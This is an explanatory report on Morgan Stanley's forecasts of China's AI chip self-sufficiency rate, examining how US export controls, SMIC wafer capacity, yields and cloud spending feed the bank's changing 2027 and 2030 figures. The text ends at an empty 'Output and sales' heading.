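# Morgan Stanley's forecasts of China's AI chip self-sufficiency under US export controls

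## What does an AI chip self-sufficiency rate measure?

Morgan Stanley, the American investment bank, publishes forecasts of China's self-sufficiency rate in artificial intelligence (AI) chips, a percentage meant to show how far Chinese companies can supply the country with these chips. In spring 2026, its analysts expected the rate to reach 86% by 2030. The forecast interests investors in chip companies and also bears on policy, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and a high rate would suggest that China can largely do without them. Whether the rate supports that conclusion depends on what it includes, much of which the analysts have not specified.

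An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind AI models. Training builds a model and requires many fast chips working together. Inference runs the finished model for users, and buyers can use slower chips for it if the cost per answer is low enough. In Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025), the analyst Wei Sun says that Chinese chips are already "good enough" for high-volume inference, but that the American company Nvidia is still well ahead in training. Morgan Stanley's analysts often use "AI GPU" for all such chips, after the graphics processors from which Nvidia developed its AI chips.

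### Who makes an AI chip

Several companies share the work of making an AI chip. A designer, such as Nvidia or China's Huawei, draws the circuits. A foundry then manufactures them on silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea do this for customers around the world, while China's designers depend mainly on the foundry SMIC. Each wafer holds dozens of separate pieces, called dies. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die, and a packaging firm joins dies and memory into the finished chip. Foundries label each generation of their technology in nanometres, such as 7 nm, with smaller numbers for denser and more efficient chips.

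A chip can therefore be Chinese in one respect and foreign in another. Chan, Yu and colleagues estimate in *China's AI Accelerators*, a Morgan Stanley note of 26 April 2026, that the MLU580, an accelerator from the Chinese designer Cambricon, costs $1,841 to make: $244 for the die, $397 for packaging and testing, and $1,200 for memory. They expect it to be "a fully localized AI chip" because SMIC makes the wafers, but they also name Samsung as a key supplier of Cambricon's memory. If the MLU580 uses Samsung's memory, nearly two-thirds of its manufacturing cost goes to a South Korean supplier.

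Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, is the leading Chinese supplier, and Chan and colleagues expect it to keep more than half of local AI chip sales through 2030. Cambricon grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and got 79% of its 2024 revenue from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2022 the US government put Cambricon on its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, which cut it off from TSMC's 7 nm production lines. Hygon sells central processors as well as accelerators. Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX design GPUs, and the teams leading the last two came from the American chip company AMD. The internet companies Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin respectively.

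These companies do not all use the same foundries. TSMC made MetaX's C500, but MetaX has chosen SMIC for the successor, the C600. Iluvatar still uses TSMC and keeps its designs within the US limits. Samsung made Kunlunxin's first chip in 2018, and Chan and colleagues expect it to remain a key supplier alongside SMIC. Samsung also makes ByteDance's own accelerator on a 4 nm process, according to valley.town's *China AI GPUs* (2026), a Korean reader's summary of Morgan Stanley's note of 11 March 2026.

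### The rules on both sides

The first US controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them came on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, closed some loopholes a year later. The tighter rules took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The limits depend on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. They also apply to foundries abroad, so TSMC may not make chips above certain thresholds for Chinese customers. In 2024 the bureau added controls on some high-bandwidth memory.

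Nvidia kept selling AI chips in China with the H20, a weaker chip that it designed to comply with the export limits. The US government restricted the H20 in 2025, then cleared it for export again the same year. By then, Chinese regulators were reportedly telling companies to avoid it, according to TrendForce's *China Accelerates AI Chip Independence Drive, Reportedly Aiming 70% Self-Sufficiency by 2027*. The market research firm also cites a Nikkei report that Shanghai wants 70% of its data centre chips to be "domestically designed or produced" by 2027, the city of Beijing is aiming for full independence by the same year, and Guiyang, a data centre hub, requires Chinese suppliers to provide 90% of the chips in new facilities. Chinese authorities also subsidise energy for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work, as Wendy Chang explains in MERICS's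 *Domestic substitution in AI chips*.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, and to take a 25% fee on the sales. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. Beijing continued to favour domestic chips. Counterpoint Research noted reports that ByteDance could not put additional Nvidia chips into new data centres, and that state procurement lists favoured Huawei and Cambricon.

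Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the US Bureau of Industry and Security dated 15 November, announced a rule to restrict this. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule also leaves foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from a Chinese designer falls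 outside the controls, which puts pressure on Iluvatar's arrangement with TSMC.

### One fraction, several answers

The self-sufficiency rate is a fraction:

**Self-sufficiency rate = Chinese suppliers' AI chip sales in China ÷ all AI chip demand in China × 100%**

The rate's numerator and denominator both depend on measurement choices, and a different choice can change the rate substantially even if Chinese factories' output stays the same.

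An Iluvatar chip made by TSMC is Chinese by design but foreign by manufacture. Shanghai's target accepts either basis. Counting by design suits an investor in Iluvatar, since the revenue goes to Iluvatar wherever the wafers are made. Someone who wants to know what China could still build if Washington closed every foreign foundry to it needs to count by manufacture, though even that count would include a chip with Samsung memory.

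"Demand" is harder to define. It could mean what Chinese buyers actually bought, or what they would have bought if the chips had been on sale. If it means actual purchases, an export ban raises the self-sufficiency rate immediately, because it removes Nvidia's sales from the total even if Chinese chipmakers sell no more than before. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from roughly 95% to zero. Taken at face value, that would mean China was close to full self-sufficiency, even though the projected output of Huawei and SMIC was a fraction of domestic demand, according to MERICS. Allowing imports again lowers the rate, even if Chinese production doesn't fall. When the H20 returned to the Chinese market, TrendForce raised its estimate of the foreign share of China's AI chip purchases from 42%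 to 49%.

Official sales figures miss some of the chips that Chinese companies use. Nvidia's reported sales to China exclude smuggled chips, though figures for Chinese buyers' spending may include them. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia meet Chinese demand without entering China. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate the total computing power available to Chinese firms, including smuggled chips and overseas rentals. A self-sufficiency rate based on that total would be lower than one that counts only chips in China.

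The last choice is the unit of measurement. Suppose Chinese buyers purchase 500,000 Chinese chips at $10,000 each and 500,000 foreign chips at $30,000 each in one year, and one foreign chip can do as much computing as 1.5 Chinese chips.

| What one counts (invented figures) | Chinese | Foreign | Self-sufficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Computing power, in Chinese-chip equivalents | 500,000 | 750,000 | 40% |
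| Money | $5 billion | $15 billion | 25% |

If TSMC makes 100,000 of the Chinese chips and chips are counted by where they are made, the self-sufficiency rate by value falls to 20%. If the total also includes another $5 billion of foreign chips that Chinese firms use in data centres abroad, the rate falls to 16%.

The invented prices match those Chan and colleagues list for Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's H200. Computing power is harder to compare than the table makes it look. Counterpoint Research puts the 910C at about 76% of the H200's processing performance, but the speeds in the bank's note (800 and 1,979 trillion operations per second) put it at 40%. Much of the gap arises because the H200 figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without that shortcut, the H200 runs at about half the listed speed.

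### What Morgan Stanley counts

Chan and colleagues give no written definition of their rate, so a reader has to infer one from the figures around it.

The self-sufficiency rate is probably domestic AI chip revenue as a share of the total market in dollars. For 2024, Morgan Stanley puts domestic revenue at $6 billion in a market of $19.1 billion, which is 31%. Its stated rate is 33%, and rounding could explain the difference. For 2030, it forecasts $51 billion in a market of $67 billion, which is 76%. valley.town reports that same rate from the March note, but the April note gives 86% with the same two dollar figures.

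Morgan Stanley leans towards measuring where chips are designed rather than where they are made. It counts chips that Samsung makes for Kunlunxin and ByteDance within US export limits as domestic supply, and its forecast of domestic revenue depends partly on them. The November 2026 rule could therefore lower the bank's self-sufficiency rate by reducing the orders that Samsung and TSMC fill for Chinese companies, without affecting SMIC.

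Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate demand from capital spending by Chinese cloud companies, telecom operators, government bodies and other buyers. They assume that the cloud companies put 40% of their capital spending into overseas data centres in 2025 and 30% from 2026, apparently to exclude that share. Rented computing power would also be excluded, since rent is not capital spending. The analysts do not say how they treat smuggled chips, and the total may well include what Chinese companies spent on them inside China. The rate is therefore most likely the revenue of Chinese chip designers as a share of spending on AI chips within China.

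Other publications from the bank use looser or different terms. Morgan Stanley's *China AI* (2026), a note of 10 May, calls the same 86% China's "semiconductor self-sufficiency rate", which would ordinarily include chips for phones and cars. Morgan Stanley's *AI in China* (2025), a public web page of 22 May, called China's path to full self-sufficiency in advanced chip manufacturing "uncertain". A high self-sufficiency rate measured by chip design would not contradict that judgement, which was about factories.

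Morgan Stanley also earns fees from companies whose prospects look better when the self-sufficiency rate is higher. Both spring notes carry its standard warning that it does or seeks business with companies its analysts cover, which may create a conflict of interest. In the April note, Chan and colleagues begin coverage of Iluvatar with a rating of Overweight, the bank's most positive stock rating. The note's disclosures list Iluvatar both as an investment banking client and as a company from which the bank expects or will seek fees within three months. SMIC, also rated Overweight, had paid the bank for other services in the previous year. Morgan Stanley states that it does not link its analysts' pay to investment banking deals, and nothing in the disclosures suggests that anyone distorted the forecast.

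## What did Morgan Stanley forecast, and how did the numbers change?

Morgan Stanley's forecasts of the self-sufficiency rate have fallen, risen and fallen again since 2025. The 2025 forecasts, which were for 2027, fell from 82% to 50%. The 2026 forecasts, which are for 2030, rose from 76% in March to 86% in April, then fell to about 70% by July. Morgan Stanley also forecast Chinese suppliers' revenue from AI chips, first in yuan (RMB) and later in dollars, and those forecasts have not always moved in the same direction as the rate.

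Morgan Stanley sends most of these notes only to clients, so some of the dates below are those of press reports.

| Date | Morgan Stanley note | Target year | Self-sufficiency rate | Market size or Chinese suppliers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 13 May 2025 (unconfirmed) | Probably *China - AI: The Sleeping Giant Awakens* | 2027 | 82% (34% in 2024) | – |
| Before the 2025 cut | Earlier revenue forecast | 2025, 2026, 2027 | – | Revenue of RMB 146, 212 and 286.5 billion |
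| 2025, before 21 October | Note cutting that forecast | 2025, 2026, 2027 | – | Revenue of RMB 58.5, 94 and 136 billion |
| Reported 21 October 2025 | Upgrade of SMIC | 2027 | – | Revenue of RMB 180 billion |
| Reported 9 December 2025 | Research on Asian chip suppliers | 2027 | 50% | Revenue of RMB 113 billion (2026) and 180 billion (2027) |
| 11 March 2026 | *China AI GPUs* | 2030 | 76% (33% in 2024) | Revenue of $51 billion in a $67 billion market |
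| 26 April 2026 | Chan and colleagues, *China's AI Accelerators* | 2030 | 86% (33% in 2024) | Revenue of $51 billion in a $67 billion market |
| 10 May 2026 | Morgan Stanley, *China AI* | 2030 | 86% (41% in 2025) | – |
| Reported 1 July 2026 | Report on the global AI chip industry | 2030 | About 70% | $91 billion market |
| Early December 2026 | *China AI GPU industry outlook post the new BIS rule* | – | No publicly reported figure | – |

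### The first forecast and the 2025 cut

The oldest of these forecasts, a self-sufficiency rate of 34% in 2024 and 82% in 2027, is the hardest to trace. Its most likely source is *China - AI: The Sleeping Giant Awakens*, a report of 13 May 2025. The summary that Morgan Stanley published on its website nine days later puts China's core AI industry at $140 billion by 2030 but gives no self-sufficiency rate. Shawn Kim (2025), the bank's head of technology research in Asia, also gave no rate in *How China Is Rewriting the AI Code*, a podcast of 10 June. He said that American chips were "far better for the moment" but that China was advancing quickly.

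Later in 2025, the analysts cut their forecasts of Chinese AI chip revenue by 60% for 2025, 56% for 2026 and 53% for 2027, according to Ramish Zafar in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. They made the cuts because of poor yield at SMIC, where they expected only 30% of the dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B to work that year. The evidence for the cuts is thin, because Zafar worked from an excerpt posted by one social media user and took the older, higher figures from another.

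Zafar also gives all six revenue figures in millions of yuan, as does Chuang Min-fen (莊閔棻) on the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, but the figures should be in billions. At the RMB 50,000 price Zafar reports for a 910B, revenue of RMB 58.5 million would mean that China's leading AI chip supplier sold 1,170 chips in a year. Investing.com gave the 2027 figure as RMB 136 billion when it covered the next revision.

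Both articles describe the money as SMIC's revenue, which is probably also wrong. The analysts multiplied output by the price of finished Ascend chips, which Huawei sells. SMIC earns only what Huawei pays it for manufacturing.

### A partial recovery

The analysts raised the 2027 forecast from RMB 136 billion to RMB 180 billion in October, according to the Investing.com report *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025). They expected China's capacity for 7 nm and more advanced chips to nearly double in 2026, partly because the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC had replaced imported equipment that had held production back. They also saw firmer demand, for instance from the state-owned operator China Mobile, which planned to install 100,000 domestic GPUs by 2028. The new forecast was still 37% below the one before the cut.

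The yuan and dollar forecasts very likely both track Chinese suppliers' AI chip revenue. In October, the analysts forecast RMB 180 billion for 2027 and said this meant growth of 62% a year from 2024, which puts 2024 revenue at about RMB 42 billion. That is $6 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate Chan and colleagues use for chip prices. The bank's 2026 notes give the same figure for Chinese suppliers' AI chip revenue in 2024.

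A forecast for 2027 appeared again in December, when Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China* (2025) reported that the analysts expected 50% self-sufficiency and had raised their 2026 revenue forecast from RMB 94 billion to RMB 113 billion. The Chinese financial news site attributed the higher revenue to demand for inference. Some Chinese designers were turning to mid-range inference chips that TSMC could make on its 6 nm or 7 nm process and that used LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory, instead of scarce high-bandwidth memory.

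Wallstreetcn presented all this as an upgrade. It was an upgrade from the reduced forecast, but a large downgrade from the earlier 82%. The RMB 180 billion figure for 2027 was also already seven weeks old.

How much of that downgrade came from the revenue cut? The press reports of the cut give no self-sufficiency rate, but it is possible to infer one. Suppose that the 82% for 2027 belonged with the original revenue forecast of RMB 286.5 billion. Total demand would then have been 286.5 ÷ 0.82, or about RMB 349 billion. If the analysts left demand unchanged, their later revenue forecasts imply these rates:

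| Forecast for 2027 | Chinese suppliers' revenue | Rate if demand is RMB 349 billion (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | RMB 286.5 billion | 82% (assumed) |
| After the cut | RMB 136 billion | 39% |
| After the October increase | RMB 180 billion | 52% |

The last figure is close to the 50% that Wallstreetcn reported. A 50% rate implies total demand of RMB 360 billion, only 3% more than the original forecast seems to have assumed. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the analysts barely changed their view of demand during 2025, and the self-sufficiency rate fell because they expected Chinese suppliers to deliver fewer chips. The 82% would then date from before the cut. That would be consistent with the figure coming from a May 2025 report, but wouldn't prove that it came from this one.

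### From 76% to 86% in under seven weeks

In March 2026, the analysts forecast a self-sufficiency rate of 76% in 2030, compared with the 82% they had forecast for 2027 the year before. According to index.vn, a Vietnamese news site, they expected Chinese suppliers' revenue to grow by about 42% a year from 2024 and the whole market by 23%. They also thought that policy support could sustain the industry at first, but that Chinese chip companies would have to prove themselves profitable to keep growing after 2028.

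In the April note, Chan and colleagues raise the 2030 rate from 76% to 86% but leave the dollar figures unchanged. They don't present this as a change. On the first page they refer to their recent report on China's AI chips and write that they "continue to believe" in a path to 86%, and neither that page nor the executive summary mentions the earlier figure. They attribute the long-run rise to more advanced factory capacity and to chips that perform better and are easier to manufacture. These reasons explain why the rate should rise between 2024 and 2030, but not why the forecast for 2030 rose between March and April.

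Greater optimism among the analysts doesn't seem to explain the change in the forecast. If they had come to expect a larger Chinese share of the same $67 billion market, their revenue forecast should have risen from $51 billion to about $58 billion, but it didn't. Their conversations with companies in the industry had turned "incrementally more constructive" over the previous month. The AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu had told them they were willing to use Chinese chips if the cost of running models on them was competitive, and Nvidia chips had become harder to get in China, which sent buyers to local suppliers. But this news was about demand in 2026, and Chinese suppliers had also started cutting prices sooner than the analysts expected.

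They may instead have calculated the published 86% on a different basis from the bank's own dollar figures, which give 76%. Leaving out about $8 billion of demand would produce the higher rate, since $51 billion in revenue is 86% of a $59 billion market. Counting chips rather than dollars might also produce it, because Chinese chips are mostly cheaper than Nvidia's. A mistake is possible too, as the two rates differ in only one digit, although the bank used 86% again in May. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

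### The date of the 41% and 86% figures

The 86% figure comes from Morgan Stanley's *China AI* note of 10 May 2026. People often quote it with a rate of 41% for 2025, and sometimes say both figures were published in 2025. An earlier date for the 86% is unlikely, because the bank's known forecasts from 2025 stop at 2027, and in December 2025 its analysts still expected only 50% by 2027. The confusion may come from *The Sleeping Giant Awakens*, which the bank published almost exactly a year before the May 2026 note and which covers many of the same topics. The fact that the 41% rate is for 2025 probably adds to the confusion.

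Judging by the 41% figure, Chinese suppliers also seem to have done better in 2025 than the analysts had forecast. Chan and colleagues put the 2025 market at $32 billion, and 41% of that is about $13 billion, or RMB 92 billion, compared with the RMB 58.5 billion forecast after the cut. Some of the difference may be due to scope, because the earlier forecast mainly covered Ascend chips from SMIC, while the 2026 notes also count chips that Samsung and TSMC make for Chinese designers.

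Getting from 41% to 86% would require Chinese suppliers to take business from foreign ones. In the April forecast, the market grows by 56% in 2026 but by only about 5% a year between 2027 and 2030. If the 41% and 86% self-sufficiency rates are applied to the market sizes for 2025 and 2030, spending on foreign chips falls by about half, from about $19 billion to $9 billion.

### A lower rate with higher sales

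By July the forecast for 2030 was down to about 70%, but of a much larger market. Yang Chen (杨宸), in *大摩重磅报告*, an article on Wallstreetcn, reported that Morgan Stanley now expected China's AI chip market to reach $91 billion. Multiplying the rate by the market size gives the expected sales:

| Forecast for 2030 | Market | Rate | Chinese suppliers' sales | Rest of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
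| March 2026 | $67 billion | 76% | $51 billion | $16 billion |
| April 2026 | $67 billion | 86% | $58 billion (calculated from the rate) | $9 billion |
| July 2026 | $91 billion | About 70% | $64 billion (calculated from the rate) | $27 billion |

Between April and July, the forecast self-sufficiency rate fell by 16 percentage points, while the sales it implies for Chinese suppliers rose by about $6 billion. The increase is $13 billion if measured from the $51 billion that the analysts stated in the spring. The July forecast is therefore better for shareholders in Cambricon or SMIC, but clearly worse for China's ability to manage without foreign chips, because the part of the market that Chinese suppliers don't serve is three times as large as in the April forecast.

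Yang gives no reason for the lower rate. The article links the market's growth to inference, which took off after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could be done cheaply, and notes that China's advanced chip factories are expanding. The simplest explanation is that the analysts raised their forecast of demand by more than they thought Chinese suppliers could match, since the forecast market size rose by 36% and the implied sales by 11%. Price cuts could also have contributed, because if Chinese suppliers charge less for the same number of chips, their share of spending falls even though they supply just as much computing power.

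### After the November 2026 rule

The analysts published another note, *China AI GPU industry outlook post the new BIS rule*, in early December 2026. The title refers to the US rule of 19 November on remote access and chip design. The note's self-sufficiency rate is not public, but the earlier forecasts give some idea of what the rule could change.

The rule makes it harder for TSMC and Samsung to produce chips for Chinese designers, and it may also move demand back to China. According to Morrison Foerster, its limits on remote access cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. The April forecast apparently leaves out Chinese cloud companies' spending on data centres abroad. If some of that money now goes into data centres in China, the market there will be larger than the analysts assumed. Chinese suppliers would probably sell more chips, but the self-sufficiency rate would fall unless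 they met most of the extra demand.

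## How does the bank turn factory capacity into a percentage?

Morgan Stanley gets its 86% forecast for 2030 by dividing $58 billion of Chinese AI chip sales by a $67 billion market. It published this calculation in a June 2026 investor presentation. The dollar figures in its April note gave only 76%, probably because the analysts had raised their sales forecast from $51 billion to $58 billion but left the old number in the text. If so, the April increase in the percentage came from higher expected sales, not a change of method.

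An earlier presentation has a similar slip. In *2026 Outlook*, Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) forecast 50% self-sufficiency in 2027 and a market of $48 billion, but they also forecast sales of RMB 136 billion, which would make the rate about 40%. They had already replaced that sales forecast with RMB 180 billion in October 2025, which gives about 54%.

The bank bases its sales figure on what Chinese chip factories can make and its market figure on what Chinese companies and public bodies will spend on data centres.

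### From wafers to sales

The supply calculation multiplies a factory's output by the price of the finished chips:

**Sales = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × price per chip**

Zafar and Chuang reported the fullest public set of inputs, which comes from the 2025 note that cut the forecasts. Huawei's Ascend 910B contains one die and the 910C contains two, so a wafer with room for 78 of the 910B has room for 39 of the 910C.

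| | 2025 (Ascend 910B) | 2027 (Ascend 910C) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 7,000 | 18,000 |
| Wafers per year | 84,000 | 216,000 |
| Chips per wafer if every die worked | 78 | 39 |
| Yield | 30% | 70% |
| Working chips per year | 1.97 million | 5.90 million |
| Price per chip | RMB 50,000 | RMB 110,000 |
| Sales, calculated from these inputs | RMB 98 billion | RMB 649 billion |
| Sales, as the bank forecast them | RMB 58.5 billion | RMB 136 billion |

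The published inputs don't reproduce the bank's results. For 2025 they give about 1.7 times the forecast, and for 2027 almost five times.

The 2025 gap may exist because 7,000 wafers a month was the rate the analysts expected SMIC to reach by December, not its average for the year. At the reported yield and price, sales of RMB 58.5 billion correspond to exactly 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month. Such a round number suggests that the analysts used it as their yearly total. This explanation is conjecture, but it is consistent with a factory that is still adding machines.

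That explanation doesn't work for 2027. Sales of RMB 136 billion would take only about 45,000 wafers at a 70% yield, fewer than in 2025, although monthly capacity is supposed to have more than doubled. For sales to match that capacity, the 910C would have to sell for about RMB 23,000, a fifth of the reported price. The analysts may have assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would keep many dies from being made into finished chips, that prices would fall steeply, or that Huawei would stockpile dies. The press reports don't include enough of the table to tell.

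### How many wafers go to AI chips

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on a process called N+2, roughly equivalent to 7 nm. Chan and colleagues expect its capacity to more than double between 2025 and 2027, but makers of phone and car chips want the same production lines. The bank therefore gives a second, smaller set of capacity figures for AI chips.

| Wafers per month | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
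|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's N+2 lines, all customers (March and April 2026) | 22,000 | 40,000 | 51,000 | – | – |
| AI chips (2025 note) | 7,000 | – | 18,000 | – | – |
| AI chips (April 2026) | 8,000 | – | – | 42,000 | 50,000 |

The April text describes the last row as China's whole "advanced-node wafer capacity", which would contradict the first row. The row almost certainly shows capacity for AI chips alone, because growth from 8,000 to 50,000 is 44% a year, the same rate as in the heading of the note's chart of capacity for local GPUs.

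On these figures, AI chips took about a third of SMIC's N+2 capacity in 2025 and would take about the same share in 2027. In 2028 they would need 42,000 wafers a month, more than 80% of the N+2 lines' 2027 capacity. Yet Chan and colleagues write that AI chips are unlikely to dominate these lines. The forecast therefore depends on much more N+2 capacity after 2027, on other foundries, or on SMIC's older N+1 process, which the bank classes as 12 nm. index.vn describes the series as covering 12 nm and below, so it probably includes N+1 wafers. Some designers already prefer N+1 because more of the dies work, although the chips are slower and use more power.

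The 2030 inputs also imply far more chips than the forecast includes. If all 50,000 wafers a month carried dies for Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR, half of the dies worked, and the chips sold at the April 2026 price of $8,571, sales would come to about $149 billion, more than twice the whole Chinese market in the forecast. The analysts must expect much lower prices, idle production lines or sales limited by demand. Their March report hints at limited demand. According to valley.town's summary, supply limits the market until 2027, after which new capacity could bring fiercer competition and lower margins.

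### What yield changes

Yield affects both the cost of a chip and the number a factory can sell. The April note allows a calculation for the Ascend 950PR. A wafer costs $12,000 and holds 116 dies, of which 30% work, and each chip needs two:

$12,000 ÷ (116 × 0.30) × 2 = about $690 of silicon per chip

At a 70% yield, the same silicon would cost about $296, a saving of $394. This would cut the total manufacturing cost by only 15%, because memory costs $1,200 per chip and packaging and testing cost $793, whatever the yield. The saving is less than 5% of the selling price.

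The effect on volume is much larger. A wafer produces about 17 finished chips, worth $149,000, at a 30% yield and about 41, worth $348,000, at 70%. For a country short of advanced factories, the number of chips per wafer matters more than the cost of each chip.

Huawei has also made the dies smaller. Each measures 480 square millimetres in the 950PR, compared with 666 in the 910C, so 116 fit on a wafer instead of 80. A smaller die is also less likely to contain a defect.

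The bank's yield assumptions are hard to reconcile. In 2025, the analysts expected the Ascend yield to rise from 30% to 70% by 2027. In April 2026, they put the yield of domestic AI chips at 20% in 2025 and about 50% in 2030. Yet the cost table in the same note lists a 70% yield for the 910B and 910C. That figure may refer to dies from TSMC, since the wafer price, yield and import mark-up all match those for a Cambricon chip that TSMC makes.

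Maintaining output can also lower yield. According to valley.town, the analysts found that SMIC was short of inspection and measurement equipment and used what it had mainly on the most important layers of each chip. This keeps wafers moving through production but probably lets more defects through.

### From cloud spending to a $67 billion market

For the market, Chan and colleagues start with $130 billion of spending on cloud infrastructure in China in 2030. They assume that 90% goes on servers, that AI servers make up 85% of those, and that accelerators account for 80% of an AI server's value:

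$130 billion × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = about $80 billion

Morgan Stanley forecasts $67 billion, or 51% of the total. The missing $13 billion could be chips for data centres abroad, where the bank expects cloud companies to put 30% of their spending. That would explain the gap if cloud companies accounted for slightly more than half of the $130 billion, but the note doesn't give their share for 2030.

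The forecast self-sufficiency rate is high partly because the analysts assume that growth in demand will slow sharply. They expect spending of $105 billion in 2026 and $130 billion in 2030, which is growth of less than 6% a year. Yet between January and April 2026, they raised their estimate of that year's investment by China's six largest internet companies by 34%, from RMB 445 billion to RMB 597 billion.

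Morgan Stanley's analysts expect spending to last mainly because of inference, the running of trained models. A company trains a model occasionally but needs chips every time someone uses it. Developers measure this use in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes. ByteDance processed 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, up from 30 trillion in September, according to *Read-across from CXMT and SMIC funding*, a 7 January 2026 note by Chan, Yen and colleagues. The analysts think Chinese internet companies' AI investments could break even by 2028 and earn margins of about 50% by 2030.

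### Are Chinese chips as cheap to use?

Factory capacity becomes sales only if customers want the chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that Chinese accelerators cost 30–60% less to own and run than the Nvidia chips available in China, counting the chips, electricity and supporting infrastructure. They conclude that these costs per token are roughly the same for the leading Chinese chips as for Nvidia's A100 and H20.

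The analysts estimated the token counts with a model of chip performance rather than measuring them on Chinese hardware. They assumed that every chip ran DeepSeek R1, a widely used Chinese AI model, handling one request at a time with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. They estimated each chip's speed from its computing power, its memory and networking bandwidth, and the share of its capacity that it would use. They then adjusted that share until the model roughly matched one published result, Nvidia's February 2025 figure of 5,899 tokens per second for the H200.

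The note's prices and speeds allow a rough check that leaves out electricity and buildings:

| Chip | Price in China | Modelled tokens per second | Price per token per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $15,000 | 1,365 | $11.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,143 | 1,033 | $11.8 |
| Nvidia H200 | $30,000 | 5,899 | $5.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $10,000 | 1,536 | $6.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | $8,571 | 1,464 | $5.9 |
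| Cambricon MLU690 | $17,143 | 2,063 | $8.3 |

The three Chinese chips easily beat the A100 and H20, but none of them beats the H200. Based on the power ratings in the note, the H200 would also use less than a third of the 950PR's electricity per token. The bank's claim is therefore reasonable when the comparison is with the A100 and H20, but much less well supported if Chinese companies can buy the H200 freely.

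Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their estimates, which rest mainly on hardware specifications even though real speed depends heavily on software. Nvidia's result already benefited from software tuning and could improve further. The fixed workload may not resemble what customers run, and commercial services usually handle many requests at once. Calibrating the model to an Nvidia chip also does little to show that it is accurate for Huawei's or Cambricon's chips, whose software is less mature.

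They also left out Nvidia's newest systems, such as the GB300, because Chinese companies can't buy them. Nvidia claims that the GB300 produces up to 50 times as many tokens per watt as the H200. Leaving them out makes sense for a forecast of chip sales inside China but not for a comparison with American AI companies or with the Nvidia systems that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Three scenarios

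The March 2026 report sets out three scenarios, which valley.town summarises:

| Scenario | Chinese factories | Foreign chips and foundries |
|---|---|---|
| Base | SMIC expands, but equipment shortages slow it down | Export controls stay and China imports few H200s |
| Optimistic | Capacity improves quickly | Chinese designers regain some access to foreign foundries |
| Pessimistic | Equipment controls tighten | Nvidia's chips become easier to buy again |

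The analysts also describe a good and a bad commercial outcome for the industry. In the good case, Chinese chips spread from inference into training and find buyers overseas, according to *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs* (2026), a news summary of the report. In the bad case, the chips become interchangeable, and suppliers compete on price until some merge or close. The public accounts give a self-sufficiency rate only for the base scenario, so readers have to calculate how much each assumption affects the rate.

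Wafer capacity for AI chips matters most on the supply side. It grows about sixfold between 2025 and 2030, while yield grows 2.5-fold. If capacity stayed at 8,000 wafers a month and sales fell in proportion, the 2030 self-sufficiency rate would drop from 86% to about 14%. If yield stayed at 20% instead, the rate would be about 35%. Both results probably overstate the drop, because the 2030 inputs seem to allow for more chips than the market would buy.

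Imports could change the self-sufficiency rate faster than any factory could. In their January note on SMIC's funding, Chan and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. At the bank's price of $30,000 each, those orders would be worth over $60 billion, more than the $50 billion it forecasts for China's entire AI chip market that year. The analysts doubted that Beijing would approve all the orders, since the H200 could displace local chips. They expected companies to use both, with H200s used to train models that would then need more chips for inference.

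## How many AI chips has China produced, and what has limited output?

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, roughly half of them Huawei's, and will probably ship more than 2 million in 2026. A shortage of dies from Chinese factories limited output at first, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has been the main limit since late 2025. Chinese suppliers have gained market share anyway, partly because Nvidia has stopped shipping its best permitted chip to China.

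### Output and sales

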